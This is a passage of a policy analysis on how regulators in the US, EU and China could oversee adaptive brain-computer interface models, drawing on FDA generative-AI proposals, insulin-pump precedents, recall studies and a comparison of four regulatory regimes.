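This decision seems sensible for an implant that only records. Participants gain a great deal from using their own phones, and a fresh review of every phone model would add little. The amount of protection depends on the tests, which the company's announcement does not describe. A personal phone also contains apps that Paradromics did not choose and connects to networks it does not control.

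Paradromics hopes to add sensory feedback later, which would require stimulation. The FDA should not automatically allow the same arrangement in that system, because a phone that is good enough for typing may not be good enough to help control current in the brain. Paradromics also expects its decoding to change. In November it announced a collaboration with the chip company NVIDIA that includes work on "adaptive neural decoding".

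### The FDA's questions about generative AI

On 18 August, eight days before the Paradromics announcement, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the agency did not say whether its ideas would fit within its current legal powers. Later FDA documents may use "SI" instead of "AI", because a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence".

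According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the paper's main proposal is to rate devices on two scales, one for how much autonomy the device has and one for how clinically significant its output is. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this structure but warns that a badly calibrated version could delay useful products.

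The two scales suit BCIs fairly well. A speech interface that shows each sentence to its user for confirmation has little autonomy, though a wrong sentence could matter greatly if the user is agreeing to surgery. An AI assistant that requested stimulation by itself would rate high on both scales. The ratings can also change even if the model stays the same, as when the speech interface starts sending sentences without confirmation and so becomes more autonomous.

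The FDA also suggests a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on the training of doctors, in which a device would first pass benchmark tests and then have to perform well in clinical use. The comparison is imperfect because a supplier can replace a language model overnight, whereas a doctor changes little in the month after passing her exams. The agency appears to recognise this problem, because it asks whether device makers should monitor the foundation model (the large general model on which they build) as well as their own.

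A supplier could give the FDA a confidential file about its foundation model, which several device makers could then refer to. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. This division of responsibility is right because a language model that summarises clinic notes well could still produce the wrong words when a paralysed woman uses it to speak.

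The most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA's paper contains 26 questions, some of them about AI agents (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). By November the agency had received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely (RAPS, *GenAI*).

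The FDA may give firmer advice within a year. Its top priorities for fiscal year 2027 include finishing its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime and drafting guidance on generative AI, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### The European Union and China

In the EU, the maker of an implant needs its notified body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that a notified body has to assess, so a learned decoder in an implant would qualify. Its maker would have to manage the quality of the training data, allow for human oversight, and protect the model against attacks such as data poisoning. The act originally applied these duties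 to medical devices from August 2027, but the EU has since moved to postpone them by a year.

The AI Act has its own version of a change control plan. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that its maker specified in advance and the notified body assessed at the start do not count as substantial modifications. However, the act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Medtronic's adaptive stimulator, which compares a brain signal with one or two thresholds, would probably fall outside it, although the stimulator affects the brain more directly than any speech decoder does.

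The act also bans AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people below the level of their awareness, and its preamble mentions that brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier. The ban does not stop lawful medical treatment, so it is aimed more at manipulative consumer products than at badly tuned stimulators.

European rules on clinical evidence may become looser. *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices*, from an EU research project, notes that a company can already market a high-risk device without a prior clinical investigation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says the reform would accept a wider range of clinical data and make it easier to rely on non-clinical evidence such as computer simulation. The reform would also encourage companies to use data from similar devices, and *How to Make Medical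 Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* warns that new high-risk implants might then reach patients with no clinical evidence of their own.

For BCIs, these changes would be reasonable in some cases and risky in others. Simulation is useful for testing a new decoder, which engineers can run on stored recordings. No simulation can yet show whether a stimulation pattern will make a particular person elated. Evidence from one implant is also a poor guide to another that has the same electrodes but a different model.

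The Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where most of the duties for high-risk systems would no longer apply to them directly. If legislators agree, the rules on learning models would have to come mainly from device law, which contains little about such models.

China's device regulator puts implanted BCIs in its highest risk class. In March 2026 it approved one from Neuracle that helps some people with spinal cord injuries grip objects with a powered glove. The regulator's 2022 guideline on AI devices treats an update that significantly affects an algorithm's performance as a major change that needs a new approval. This rule is closer to the ordinary American supplement than to a change control plan.

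Other Chinese policy on BCIs focuses less on individual devices. Ethics guidelines issued in 2024 tell researchers to protect participants' autonomy, and a 2025 plan from seven government departments aims for major technical advances by 2027. A government that wants both quick progress and a new approval for each important model change will probably soon have to choose between them or adopt something like the American plans.

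### The precedent of automated insulin dosing

The FDA has already regulated one kind of closed-loop system whose parts change at different speeds. Between March 2018 and December 2019, it created separate categories for glucose sensors, insulin pumps and dosing controllers designed to work with one another. It put all three in its middle risk class and set binding requirements for each, called special controls.

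The sensor rules set accuracy requirements, for example 95% confidence that more than 87% of readings fall within 20% of a blood test. A pump has to authenticate the controller that sends it commands, keep the patient safe if the connection fails, and record critical events. The controller's maker has to show that its software doses safely with the sensors and pumps it supports. A company can therefore improve the controller without proving again that the pump delivers the right amount of insulin.

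A closed-loop brain implant has parts similar to those of an automated insulin pump system: electrodes that record brain activity, a model that selects the stimulation and a stimulator that delivers it. The requirements for pumps would apply almost unchanged to the stimulator. They would also have prevented the worst weakness of the old MiniMed pumps, which accepted commands from any sender.

The FDA currently takes a more cautious approach to BCIs than it does with its insulin device categories. In its 2021 guidance, it gives the example of a system with electrodes from one company, decoding software from a second and a robotic arm from a third, and says it intends to evaluate the whole system. This is probably right for now, because the insulin categories depend on something that BCIs often lack.

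An insulin controller has a measurable target, and it uses the difference between the patient's glucose level and that target to choose the next dose. Patients, doctors and regulators can use the same glucose readings to judge whether the controller works, for example by calculating how much of the time glucose stays in range. Since 2008 the FDA has accepted a computer simulation of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests of dosing software.

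Some brain implants come close to this. An epilepsy device can count seizures, though imperfectly, and a motion sensor can measure tremor. Medtronic's controller for Parkinson's disease tracks band power, which is a rougher guide to symptoms.

For mood there may be no equivalent of *g* or *g**, which is also why patients who change their own brain stimulation would have trouble judging the result. Sadness at a funeral, for example, is not an error. Speech does have a definite target, the sentence the user meant, but the decoder has no access to it except through the signal it is trying to decode. Only the user can identify the mistakes, and she may be too tired to correct them all.

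The precedent is therefore more useful for regulating the stimulator than the model. Regulators could set common rules for authentication, limits and fallback modes now, but they have no comparable basis for a common rule on how accurate a mood controller must be.

### What recalls show about review before sale

The case for letting models change after approval would be weaker if premarket review reliably found dangerous devices. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, examined 193 devices that received premarket approval between 2014 and 2023, nearly three quarters of them implantable.

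By July 2025, 68 of the devices (35.2%) had had a serious recall, and 20 (10.4%) had had one in the most serious class (Craven 2026, *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*). The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, but the pivotal studies had typically followed patients for only six to nine months.

More than a third is a high proportion of devices to recall after they had passed the FDA's most demanding review. However, a recall can be as simple as a software update, and it does not mean that the device injured anyone. Some of the recalls may even show that monitoring worked.

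Mooghali and colleagues attributed 71.7% of the recalls to causes that arose before the devices went on sale, most often in their design. Better premarket testing might have found some of those flaws. But reviewers had looked at these devices carefully and missed them, and few features of the devices or their trials predicted which ones would later have a serious recall. The study covered only 193 devices, so it could have missed moderate differences.

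It did find that a third of the devices whose pivotal study had no control group later had a recall in the most serious class, compared with 6.3% of those tested against a concurrent control group. This is a concern for BCIs because their trials often lack a control group, as there are few participants and no convincing sham version of speech. The two sets of devices may have differed in other ways, so the trial design may not be the cause.

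AI devices seem to fail sooner. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had 182 recalls between them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many AI devices reach the market by a route that requires no prospective human testing, so these figures are a better guide to devices authorised on weak evidence than to a BCI that has been through a pivotal trial. The FDA's breakthrough programme speeds the development of promising treatments and has admitted several BCIs. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) reports that 17 of 160 devices in the programme had been recalled by mid-2025. Many of the 160 were new, so the number of recalled devices will probably rise.

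If a company retrains a decoder monthly, it will have released about 31 versions by the time a typical recall occurs. Regulators reviewing the device before sale can learn a good deal about the electrodes, the surgery and the first version of the decoder, but not much about the 31st.

### Four ways to regulate a changing model

| Regime | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
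| Freeze the model | Any version the regulator has not reviewed | Harm that develops as the brain signal drifts | Declining performance and slow repairs |
| Authorise changes in advance | New versions that fail an agreed test | Faults that the test does not measure | Repeated testing, often with the user's help |
| Approve a stimulation range | Requests outside the range, from any model | Harm within the range, and all decoding errors | Less room for adaptation |
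| Expand authority in stages | Slow or rare harms, if someone recognises them | Harms that nobody reports | Years of monitoring, and more risk for the first users |

Freezing the model is the easiest rule to understand and enforce. The regulator knows exactly what it approved, and investigators know what was running when something went wrong. But the user's brain keeps changing, so a frozen decoder that was excellent in March may be poor by September. A user who depends on it for speech would then have to choose between the approved decoder and an unapproved one that works better. Freezing makes more sense for a simple controller such as Medtronic's, because a clinician can adjust its thresholds as the patient changes without replacing the algorithm.

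Changes authorised in advance suit decoders better, and US law already allows them. The danger is that a company will train its models to pass the agreed test, while qualities outside it get worse. Small permitted losses can also add up. Under the rule imagined earlier, each decoder could have an error rate one point higher than its predecessor's. After *n* updates the rate could be

*e*ₙ = *e*₀ + 0.01*n*,

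so an initial 3% could become 15% after twelve monthly updates, all of them within the plan. The remedy is to compare every version with the original as well as with the last one. The test also needs a fixed set of unusual sentences, so that a decoder doesn't improve its average by becoming worse at the things people seldom say.

With an approved stimulation range, the regulator would examine the limits and the hardware that enforces them, and the company could change the model freely within those limits. Of the four regimes, only this one protects the patient from an untested model, including one installed by an attacker, but it offers no protection for a BCI that only records.

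By law, premarket approval (PMA) requires evidence that a device is effective as well as safe. Keeping currents within the permitted range doesn't show that the device is effective, since a controller that picked currents at random could do the same. The regulator would need a minimum standard of benefit, such as requiring each new model to do at least as well as fixed stimulation at a setting the clinician has tested. The range has to come from tests of how that patient feels and behaves, because currents too low to damage tissue can still cause mania.

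Staged authority would start a model with very little power and give it more as evidence accumulates. A stimulator might first adapt only in the clinic, then at home within a narrow range, and later within a wider one. The finding that serious problems often appear years after approval supports this gradual approach. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* suggests a related approach, in which clearances lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data. If an implant's clearance lapses, the model should return to its previous stage so that the patient doesn't lose treatment.

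Staged authority depends on evidence that regulators have been bad at collecting. In November 2026, Kenner reported in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* on a study that found the FDA had let some companies file late, incomplete or inaccurate reports. The researchers estimated that this left at least 12,000 adverse events uncounted. A company also has a reason not to look for harms if its model gains authority when few are found.

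To show with 95% confidence that stimulation causes fewer than one episode of mania per 100 patient-years, a company would need about 300 patient-years without an episode. With 50 users, that would take six years, and the company would have to restart the count if a new model differed enough from the old one.

A regulator can combine these regimes, and for stimulators it probably should. The tested range would apply from the first day, whatever the model does. The company could retrain the model under an authorised plan, but widening the range would require evidence from patients and the people who live with them, collected by someone other than the company. A speech decoder that cannot stimulate needs only a plan, a fixed comparison with the original model, and an easy way for the user to return to the version she preferred.
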